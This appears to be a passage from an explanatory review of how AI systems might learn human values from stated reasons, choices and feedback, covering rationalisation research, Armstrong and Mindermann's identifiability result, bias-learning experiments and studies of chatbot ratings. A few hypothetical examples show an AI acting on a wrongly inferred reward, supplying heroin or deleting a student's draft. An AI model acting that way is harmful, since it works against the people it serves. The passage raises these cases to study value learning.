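The card example shows that people hold wrong beliefs about their vision in general, but also that introspection can improve, since they correct those beliefs by paying attention. The dishes example is more worrying for anyone who asks people about preferences, because Schwitzgebel was paying attention and still missed a feeling that somebody else could see. A renter who says that a flat doesn't feel gloomy might be wrong in the same way. The experiments on homes and films don't rule this out, because participants reported how much they cared about a kitchen, not how it made them feel.

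### Can an invented reason be useful?

Fiery Cushman, who co-wrote the study on three principles of harm, thinks that invented reasons can improve later decisions. He says that people rationalise when they act first and then come up with beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and that they often adopt those beliefs and desires.

A reason that someone works out after acting can still be true and useful. Working out reasons this way would lead to error if people acted only from good reasoning or by mistake, but they also act from instinct, habit and social norms. Natural selection, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so they usually guide people well without reasoning. Someone who jumps back from a snake by instinct might conclude that snakes are dangerous. That belief didn't cause the jump, but it is true, and they can use it to decide where to camp. The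 belief that snakes shoot crossbows would also explain the jump, but they are unlikely to adopt it because of what they already know about animals. Cushman compares this to Bayesian inference, in which a person considers both how well each explanation fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand.

Cushman calls a reason made up after a decision a useful fiction, because it can guide later decisions even though it did not cause the first. A renter might turn down a ground-floor flat on a gut feeling and then conclude that they did so because they want to feel safe. At the next viewing, on the fifth floor, they ask about the lock on the front door, which the gut feeling alone would not have prompted them to do.

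Several commentators replied that most rationalisation is less innocent. Jonathan Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who buys a newspaper and receives $20 in change instead of $1. She keeps the money, telling herself that the cashier is a fool and once sold her a damp paper. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her reason doesn't report why she kept the money, and it isn't a commitment either, because she wouldn't apply it to other people. It also blocks criticism, since she would look for another excuse rather than return the money if someone convinced her that the old paper was dry.

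Others, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubt that rationalisation has much effect. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer point to an experiment in which people who wrongly believed they had just chosen one holiday destination over another raised their rating of it by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale. Dahl and Waltzer also dispute one of Cushman's main illustrations. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood, and Cushman suggests that they are following a taboo and could infer from their own behaviour that the food is dangerous. But most of the mothers interviewed already believed it was dangerous.

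Dahl and Waltzer argue that people's reasons usually do guide their judgements. In one of their studies, 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these pointed out that he had no part in the situation. In a second study, the man had tried to kill the five, and only 27% thought pushing him was wrong. Changing the fact that people cite, and seeing whether their judgements change, is the right kind of test for a cause. The share who objected fell by 54 percentage points, but under 41% of all participants in the first study had given this reason, so the man's part in the situation may also have mattered to people who hadn't mentioned it. However, a would-be killer also differs from an innocent bystander in other ways, such as seeming to deserve punishment, and these may explain some of the drop.

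In his reply, Cushman accepts that some rationalisation serves a person's interests or self-image and some improves their reasoning. He argues that experiments find weak effects partly because researchers trick people into making random choices, which offer little to learn from. That is a fair explanation of the weak evidence, but if Cushman is right, people who rationalise their choices should plan better afterwards, and his article offers little evidence that they do. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, suggest a different benefit. A person who adopts the reasons they give becomes easier for others to predict, even if the reasons are false.

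Cushman's argument is also limited as a guide to modelling values, because by "useful" he means useful for survival and reproduction. He leaves it to philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. An inherited suspicion of strangers, for example, might once have helped people survive, but someone who turned it into a considered belief about their neighbours wouldn't learn anything about their own values by doing so.

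### Learning one's own values

Two AI alignment researchers have proposed that people have to learn their own values from evidence, as they learn about anything else. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was following my family's script" seems to be correcting a mistaken belief. On this proposal, the brain keeps something like a map of the person's values and updates it using feelings of reward, such as pleasure and disgust, which are evidence about the values rather than the values themselves.

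The researchers illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. They then learn that it consists of ant larvae, feel disgusted and think less of it. Next they hear that it is healthy and, because they already value health, think better of it again without any new pleasure. Finally, they reflect that disgust at insects may be automatic, so their disgust is weak evidence that eating larvae conflicts with anything they care about.

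Statisticians call the last step "explaining away". Suppose the person initially thinks there is a 20% chance that eating larvae goes against their values and, independently, a 50% chance that they have an automatic aversion to insects. Either would always produce disgust, and nothing else would. Feeling disgusted raises the probability that eating larvae goes against their values from 20% to 33%. If they then learn that they do have the aversion, that probability falls back to 20%, because they would have felt disgusted whether or not it went against their values.

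One objection is that this assumes people have fixed values to discover. Someone who looks forward to a dish and finds it disappointing has learned about the dish, but someone who gives up a teenage ideal may simply have changed, without having held their adult values all along. The researchers reply that they are describing how people reason, which is as though they had real values to discover. Whether people do have such values is a separate question. The researchers compare values to a computer-generated apple on television. The apple doesn't exist, but a viewer can still learn about its shape and notice if it turns into a different apple.

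A second objection uses the same comparison. If half the screen turns blue, either the television is faulty or the apple has changed, and someone could look at a real apple to find out. Values can't be checked this way, so two people could have much the same feelings and disagree about which ones to dismiss. One would refuse to enter a machine that gave them perfect but false experiences, and the other would attribute the refusal to squeamishness. The researchers accept that the evidence may never settle this, because the answer also depends on each person's initial assumptions.

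The reply makes the proposal more modest and easier to reconcile with the evidence that people construct some preferences when asked. It also gives stated reasons a use whether or not they report causes. Someone who says "that's only squeamishness" tells a listener which of their own reactions to discount. Such remarks might help to show whether a person endorses their disgust, which can't be inferred from behaviour if they would leave the larvae on the plate either way.

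### Collecting what people endorse

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect endorsements directly. They define a value as a set of criteria that someone pays attention to when choosing and that matter to them as part of living well. A person picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and intimate. Only intimacy reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

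They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In the second, a parent asks how to make a son do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how a chatbot should respond. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised their answers on a "values card", which they could correct.

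Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one card's value to another's. They were asked whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A value ranks high if many arrows lead to it, especially from other high-ranking values.

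The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. About 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The arrows in the graph formed only one small loop. On the abortion question, people who had considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts, though the evidence is one value on one question.

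Their definition refers to criteria people use in choosing, which is a claim about causes. But they tested only whether people endorsed the cards, and didn't compare the cards with anyone's actual choices. That may be enough if the aim is to collect commitments, provided the commitments are the participants' own.

When two people's cards seemed equivalent, the system used one card for both, and 95% of participants said that their shared card represented them well. Their approval may be weak evidence, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended faces they had rejected. One could test this by giving some participants a stranger's card on a different theme and counting how many accept it. People also picked cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers see this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations,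 but cards vague enough to suit almost anything would produce the same result.

In one published interview, a participant began by calling abortion murder, but the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", was about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate their own. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide the chatbot's conversations with everyone, although the purpose of the study was to build a shared guide. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". The card included neither this condition nor the participant's original conviction about abortion.

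The votes about wisdom have a similar weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed. They also acknowledge that the results may not hold in other cultures, and that they hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. Participants had therefore approved descriptions of their values without seeing how a chatbot would act on them. To test the commitments, the researchers could show each participant unlabelled answers, some that followed their card and some that didn't, and see which ones they preferred.

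## Can choices alone separate what people value from their mistakes?

A developer who distrusts people's stated reasons might have a system learn their values from their choices instead. Someone who keeps renting light flats presumably likes light. But people also choose badly, so the system has to decide which choices to discount. A renter who takes the flat with the charming agent may have fallen for a sales technique, or may think a pleasant agent makes for a better tenancy.

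The logistic choice rule treats mistakes as random. Random mistakes average out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without some assumption about how people go wrong, their behaviour puts no limit on what they might value. No further choices would solve this problem, although better-designed choices can often distinguish between attribute weights that fit the same choices.

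### Splitting behaviour in two

Armstrong and Mindermann write a person's behaviour as

π = p(R)

The reward, R, scores how good each action is in each situation by the person's own standards. The planner, p, is whatever turns that reward into actions, including every bias, memory lapse and false belief. The policy, π, lists what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an AI already has all of π, so it can predict the person perfectly and would learn nothing from watching longer. It still has to work out how much of the behaviour came from R and how much from p.

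Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy, and some are absurd. Let Rπ be a reward that gives one point for the action the person would take in a situation and nothing for any other. Three pairs then fit any behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | Why it fits | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the highest-scoring action | Rπ | The person's actual choice always scores highest | Keep the person doing exactly what they do now |
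| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The reward makes no difference | Nothing in particular |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest-scoring action | −Rπ | The person's actual choice always scores lowest | Get the person to do anything else |

The same method works on a planner and reward that match our ordinary judgements about what someone wants and where they make mistakes. If we reverse the reward and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. An AI that adopted the reversed reward would work against everything the person wanted.

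A reader's comment on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more everyday example. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. They may want coffee and not want heroin. Or they may wish they drank less coffee but be unable to wake up without it. Or they may want heroin and be abstaining by mistake, since they would seem delighted after trying it. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, but an AI would buy coffee if it acted on the first, help the person cut down if it acted on the second, and supply heroin if it acted on the third.

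### An agent with two buttons

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong shows that the problem can remain even when we know exactly how an agent works. The example agent's entire program is to press button 0 repeatedly, switch between buttons 0 and 1 whenever an outsider presses a third button, X, and shut down after a fixed number of turns.

The agent may value pressing button 0, in which case X overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may value pressing button 1, in which case X frees it, like a release from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button the agent enjoys pressing. A helpful AI would keep X from being pressed in the first case, press it once in the second and leave it alone in the third.

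One commenter replied that the agent has no values, any more than a retractable pen does when someone clicks it. That seems right about the agent, but Armstrong answered that many human values behave similarly, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them. If someone becomes devout after a bereavement, their friends may all agree about what the person now does but disagree about whether grief overrode, revealed or changed the person's values.

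### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. To test whether this principle rules out the absurd pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for the sensible pair is a million characters long. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, for instance by awarding a point for doing whatever the policy does. The program for each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the sensible one, and could be much shorter if a shorter program can generate the policy. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two extra minus signs.

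Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the size of every bias and account for why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The absurd pairs leave all of this out, as when the planner is assumed to be perfect and nothing anyone does counts as a mistake.

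A critic has replied that human behaviour might really come from those values and biases, in which case the sensible pair could be its shortest description. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to generate the policy from the sensible pair first. This is a fair objection to the unproved part of the argument, but even if it is right, the reverse of the sensible pair is only two minus signs longer.

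Even that lead depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character, or one that does the same for its reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some contrived languages, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

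The same critic objected that this reasoning would undermine physics too, since physicists also choose between theories that fit the same observations. Armstrong's post on preference uncertainty describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers could use this theory safely because its predictions are the same as general relativity's. But an AI that acts on inferred values also needs the right explanation. If it picks the wrong one for someone's coffee habit, it will do the wrong thing for them, even if it predicts the habit accurately.

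### Assumptions that break the tie

The result doesn't prevent an AI from predicting what people will choose, since all the compatible pairs make the same predictions. An AI can also infer people's values if we assume something about the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys economists' and computer scientists' methods for doing this, most of which assume that people choose roughly what serves them best. One system learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Most people plan drives well enough for the assumption to be useful here.

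Inferring values from choices works less well when people make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An AI that accounts for people underestimating how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. One that wrongly attributes the missed deadline to a preference for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

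If we know a person's bias, it can even make their values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation with a reward on either side of a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal their preference.

Recent formal work shows how much the answer depends on what we assume about how people choose. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even if we know how someone plans and they plan almost perfectly, their behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. Roughly speaking, giving someone a bonus for entering a room and taking it back when they leave won't change what they do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers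 someone who is still learning what works for them. If we assume only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can infer their favourite action in each situation but generally not how they rank the rest. We can infer more if they choose better actions more often, exactly as the logistic rule describes, but to do that they would already have to know what every action was worth.

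When several rewards still fit, an AI could act cautiously by choosing whatever does best under the least favourable of them, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This is sensible once other assumptions have narrowed the list, but without such assumptions the list includes every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, in that case, whatever the AI does will be at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome under one of those rewards.

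### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which some squares were good and others were bad. Some people were short-sighted, others gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to learn both how each person planned and what they wanted.

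The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across many similar tasks, which rules out explaining the person's behaviour in each task with a new bias. That assumption isn't enough, because a person with reversed values and a reversed planner would also behave consistently across tasks. They therefore tried two additions. In one version, the network first saw 7,000 tasks in which it knew what the person wanted. In the other, it started from a nearly perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They measured how much of the available reward an AI would earn by pursuing the values it had inferred.

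| Assumption about the planner | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither addition | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theoretical problem in practice. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, the network with neither addition predicted 72% of moves correctly when the researchers rearranged the walls, but it earned only about 3% of the available reward. The network that started from a nearly perfect planner predicted 64% of moves and earned about 89% of the reward. A developer choosing by predictive accuracy would have picked the network that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

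Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because neural networks plan imprecisely. For the same simulated person, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while both ways of learning the planner recovered about 87%. Better networks should reduce that loss, but learning the planner would still require the additional assumptions. The experiments also involved no real people, whose biases may differ between choosing lunch and choosing a flat.

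In some settings, researchers can realistically know some rewards in advance. Tennis players serve to win the point, so researchers can use their serves to infer what they believe about the opponent, as Rawat and Rust discuss. The goal is rarely so obvious when people choose between flats or chatbot answers.

### Looking for preferences in mental models

We could also look at how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a large bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same move. The steps in her thinking would distinguish them if we could tell which steps were about the cards and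 which were about Bob, and Alice could also tell us her goal herself.

Armstrong built a research agenda on this idea, which he explains in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He thinks people's words and actions can both misrepresent their preferences. He looks for preferences in people's mental models, where they picture two outcomes and judge one to be better. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might picture going alone and going with a friend, and prefer going with a friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because the model covers only a small part of the world.

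An AI would then combine many partial preferences into one overall score. By default, it would add up preferences about the world. It would blend preferences about what sort of person to be so that none was left largely unsatisfied. People's views about their own preferences could override these defaults. Armstrong wants an adequate result that stays close to the person's starting point. He distrusts methods that only look for a self-consistent set of values, because someone could drift a long way from their present values before reaching one.

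People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, so Armstrong also proposes that the AI estimate how someone would react if a short hypothetical prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, brought a subject to mind in the coming week. The AI would treat each prompt as the first, to avoid counting changes caused by earlier ones. Some prompts would raise new issues, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong said such questions would partly reveal preferences and partly create them. Lichtenstein's student would presumably have favoured one bet when asked to choose and the other when asked about price. Armstrong's agenda would include both judgements, but someone would still have to decide how to combine them.

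Another critic doubts that anything in the mind corresponds to a discrete preference. On this view, "preference" is our name for patterns in the decisions that some process produces, much as "climate" is our name for patterns in the weather. A complete map of the process might then have no part that we could label as the person's values. Armstrong's *preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests the reply that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict what they will do. If so, he doesn't have to find preferences in the brain, but he still needs a reason for attributing one set instead of another, and his own result shows that behaviour can't provide it.

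*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values may have no common scale. If so, a single score might distort those values even if the AI had perfectly separated them from mistakes.

### When people's reports break the tie

If we ask people which of their choices were mistakes, their answers will contain errors too. A formula from Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, helps to show which errors matter:

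ℓ = η + βΔ

Here ℓ is the log odds of choosing one option over another, which is the quantity inside the logistic rule. Δ is how much better the option is by the person's own standards after full consideration. β is how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η is any tendency to choose the option regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the answer on the right. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three. An even split could mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that people rarely notice.

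Suppose η comes from the agent's charm and adds 1 to the log odds, so a renter who finds two flats equally good takes the charming agent's flat 73% of the time. If we subtract a reported tendency η′, the inferred difference in value is

Δ′ = (ℓ − η′)/β = Δ + (η − η′)/β

If the renter insists that charm is part of what they value, η′ is 0 and the flat looks better by 1 even though it is no better. If the renter had paid half as much attention, the same error would make it look better by 2. More choices can't correct this, because they only measure ℓ more precisely. The opposite error is just as damaging. Someone who is ashamed of enjoying a pleasant agent's company may dismiss a real preference as a weakness, and the AI will then leave it out of its model of what they value. If many people feel the same shame, averaging their reports won't correct the error.

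Errors about attention don't change the ranking if they are the same for every comparison. For example, overstating β by half shrinks all the inferred differences by a third. Uneven errors can reverse the ranking. In an example of Xing's, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C, because B's advantage over C is especially easy to see. If we show each pair 100 times, B wins 128 comparisons and A wins 120, so a model that ignores attention and gives each option a single score ranks B first, even though most people chose the better option in every pair.

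Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Any single set of scores left at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, whereas chance alone would leave an average of 2.5%. Uneven attention could produce this pattern, but Xing acknowledges that combining votes from people with different tastes or questions could too.

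Other errors do no harm, including one that worried Nisbett and Wilson. Their shoppers denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. If they had also agreed that position shouldn't count, a researcher could have measured its effect by rearranging the stockings and then subtracted it. The shoppers would have been wrong about what caused their choices, but they would still have told the researcher which influence to discount, which the choices alone couldn't show. A wrong explanation of a mistake is also harmless if the person correctly calls it a mistake and the AI doesn't use the explanation to predict new cases. Random slips average out over many reports if they don't favour any particular option.

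A halo effect is more dangerous because a renter who overrates a kitchen doesn't know their rating needs correcting. They may be right that good kitchens matter to them and still lead the AI to record too high a value for this one.

Using reports as the tie-breaker also requires us to assume that they are evidence of what people value. Saying "that was a mistake" is itself behaviour, and a person with reversed values and a reversed planner would say it on exactly the same occasions. Most of us make this assumption without thinking, but people's views about mistakes can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument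 for one side. An AI could therefore infer different values from the same choices, depending on whether it asked people before or after they heard the argument.

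## Can an AI recover the components from human feedback, and does it need them?

An AI that learns what people value can use both what they choose and what they say they want. The public PRISM dataset contains both kinds of data about chatbots. In late 2023, participants from around the world rated how important it was to them that a chatbot's answers were factual, safe, creative and so on. Most then held about six conversations. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100.

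Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these marks from 1,396 people. They tested whether people who say they care about an attribute give higher marks to answers that have more of it.

### Stated priorities and the marks people give

The result depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They first used software to compute a text cue for each of seven attributes. For example, it counted numbers and capitalised words for factual content, counted phrases of caution for safety, and compared the meaning of the answer with that of the question for helpfulness. People's priorities had no detectable effect on the weights of these cues. When someone rated an attribute one standard deviation higher relative to their other priorities, the weight on the matching cue rose by only 0.09 points on average, which could easily be chance.

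Chen and colleagues then replaced the cues with other people's perceptions. After each conversation, participants had rated how factual, safe or creative their favourite answer was. The researchers averaged these ratings for each of the 21 language models and gave every answer its model's average. The same difference in priorities now raised the weight by 0.93 points. When the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the effect disappeared, so people weren't simply giving higher marks to better models.

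The software was measuring the wrong things. How many numbers and names an answer contained had almost no relation to how factual people found it. A researcher with only these text measures might have wrongly concluded that people don't know what they want from a chatbot. Comparing the text measures with people's perceptions isn't entirely fair, though, because averaging many people's perceptions removes a lot of noise. An effect of 0.93 points is also small on a 100-point scale.

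The weights on the features themselves were larger. The table shows how much the mark changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, among answers to the same message and with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the answer | Change in mark |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Closeness in meaning to the message | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
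| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey of priorities didn't include it. People tended to see longer answers as more factual, so some may have rewarded length because it made an answer seem informative. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so we can't tell from a preference for 60 words over 30 whether the same person would prefer 600 over 300.

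Some participants did mention length in their written comments. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers every time would have a weight about 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. A smaller effect remained when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their software found only about a fifth of the requests, so the true relationship is uncertain. But people's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict their weight on length at all, so a developer who wants to know about a particular cue should probably ask people about it directly.

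Participants also rated how important each attribute had been in choosing their favourite answer. These importance ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on that attribute, but hardly followed the text measures. The importance ratings may have been accurate, but they may also reflect a halo effect, because people rated importance and performance together, for an answer they already liked.

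### How much personal data adds

People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. If the weights on length follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers when everything else is equal. Six conversations per person aren't enough to identify them. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. In their simulations, so little data gave a correlation near zero even when the differences between people were real.

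Personal information did little to improve predictions. A model that used the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other personal information did better. Adding demographic details lowered accuracy. Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible model, still the same for everyone, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

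*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation with 530 participants from the original study, who returned two years later. They talked to four chatbots built on Meta's Llama models, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each chatbot's answer to the opening message was the one participants liked best.

| Chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% |
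| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on everyone's ratings. After full conversations, people rated the personalised chatbot only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on pooled ratings, and they didn't rank it first significantly more often. The chatbot that received a description did worst, largely because its answers were shorter. In 2023, participants had described the AI they wanted, and 92% agreed that what they wrote still reflected their preferences, so the descriptions hadn't simply gone out of date.

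The personalised chatbot breaks preferences into components by representing each person as a weighted mixture of patterns it learned from all the users. But nobody has named those patterns, so a user who looked up their own weights would learn nothing from them.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and statements about their values and wishes. It read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots. Taken together, its rankings gave the four chatbots almost the same relative popularity as participants' real rankings did. But it identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Predictions based on participants' own marks were right about their first-ranked chatbot 69% of the time.

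### Choosing the attributes in advance

The weights in these personalised models are hard to estimate or impossible to interpret. Other researchers have tried to build models with named components, and the simplest approach is to choose the names first. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used 19 attributes to predict which of two comments on Reddit, a website with thousands of discussion forums, would get more votes. Nine attributes concerned style, such as humour, formality and empathy, and ten were broad values, such as security, tradition and achievement.

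They first had a large language model rewrite real comments at five levels of each attribute while keeping the meaning the same. The versions of one comment, for example, ranged from sneering to gushing. Small models then learned from these rewrites to recognise which of two texts had more of an attribute. The rewriting matters because attributes tend to occur together in ordinary comments, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. A preference model then took each post and comment as input and gave the 19 attributes weights that added up to 1 and could change from one comment to the next. It combined the weighted attribute information with its own representation of the comment.

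Across 45 forums, this model predicted the more popular comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a similar model without the attributes. The weights looked sensible. For example, length mattered a lot on a forum where historians answer questions, and sarcasm mattered on one about causing trouble by obeying orders.

Unlike the weights in the additive model, these weights show how much the model uses an attribute, but not whether the attribute counts for or against a comment. The model can also bypass the attributes, because it reads the comment directly. Li and colleagues withheld the attribute information more and more often during training so that the finished model could work without it.

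The researchers checked some of the weights by having people compare comments from the history forum. Stimulation, which the model weighted heavily, had a correlation of 0.10 with votes. Security and power, which it weighted lightly, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. This order matches the model's weights, but each figure comes from only 100 pairs of comments, and chance could produce anything between about −0.2 and 0.2. The votes also came from whole communities, so even stronger correlations wouldn't show what any one voter cared about.

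### Turning reasons into dimensions

A list of components chosen in advance may leave out what matters for a particular kind of choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model write the list instead. They point out that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, not universities that come early in the alphabet. People know this without thinking, but an ordinary statistical model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

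For films, the language model looked at many pairs and gave reasons for choosing each film. It grouped the reasons into themes and turned these into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth, humour and visual spectacle. It then judged which film in a pair had more of each quality, and the researchers converted these judgements into scores. They also used an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and for each dimension found the weighted sum of those numbers that best reproduced the scores. They could then describe a person's taste with ten weights, one for each dimension, fitted to that person's choices. This is the additive model again, with attributes proposed by a language model.

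The researchers tested the method on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices each. Predictions from the ten dimensions were more accurate than predictions from ten random combinations of the embedding's numbers, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. They were also at least as accurate as predictions from the ten combinations that capture the most variation between options. The named dimensions are therefore a good ten-number summary, but these comparisons don't show how much more accurate predictions from the whole embedding would be. The method may suit chatbot answers less well, because its dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with about 15% for films or dilemmas, and the chatbot dimensions overlapped more.

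Some participants could correct the model after each choice. They saw three inferences, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could remove an inference they disagreed with, and another could change how strong it was. The table shows how many percentage points these corrections added to the accuracy of the ten-dimension model.

| Correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
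| Changing their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four cases, most of all when the model had seen few choices. This is some evidence that the dimensions correspond to things people can recognise in their own preferences. But participants preferred the profile that used their corrections in all four cases, including the one where the corrections didn't improve accuracy, so preferring a profile doesn't reliably show that it predicts a person's choices better.

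The reasons behind the dimensions also came from a language model, not from the people making the choices. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the model supplied reasons that would generally seem plausible. It probably wouldn't suggest that someone chose a film because it appeared on the right. Leaving out such influences helps if the aim is to learn what people would endorse, but a developer looking for unwanted influences in the data would have to find them another way.

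### Finding the features first and naming them later

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned the components from data. They took pairs of chatbot answers, subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active features. It learned 32 recurring differences between answers, about four of which applied to any given pair.

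The features had no names yet, so a language model looked at five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the answers differed, such as in using emojis or refusing a request. Another model used the description to label new pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if those labels didn't match its actual values. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

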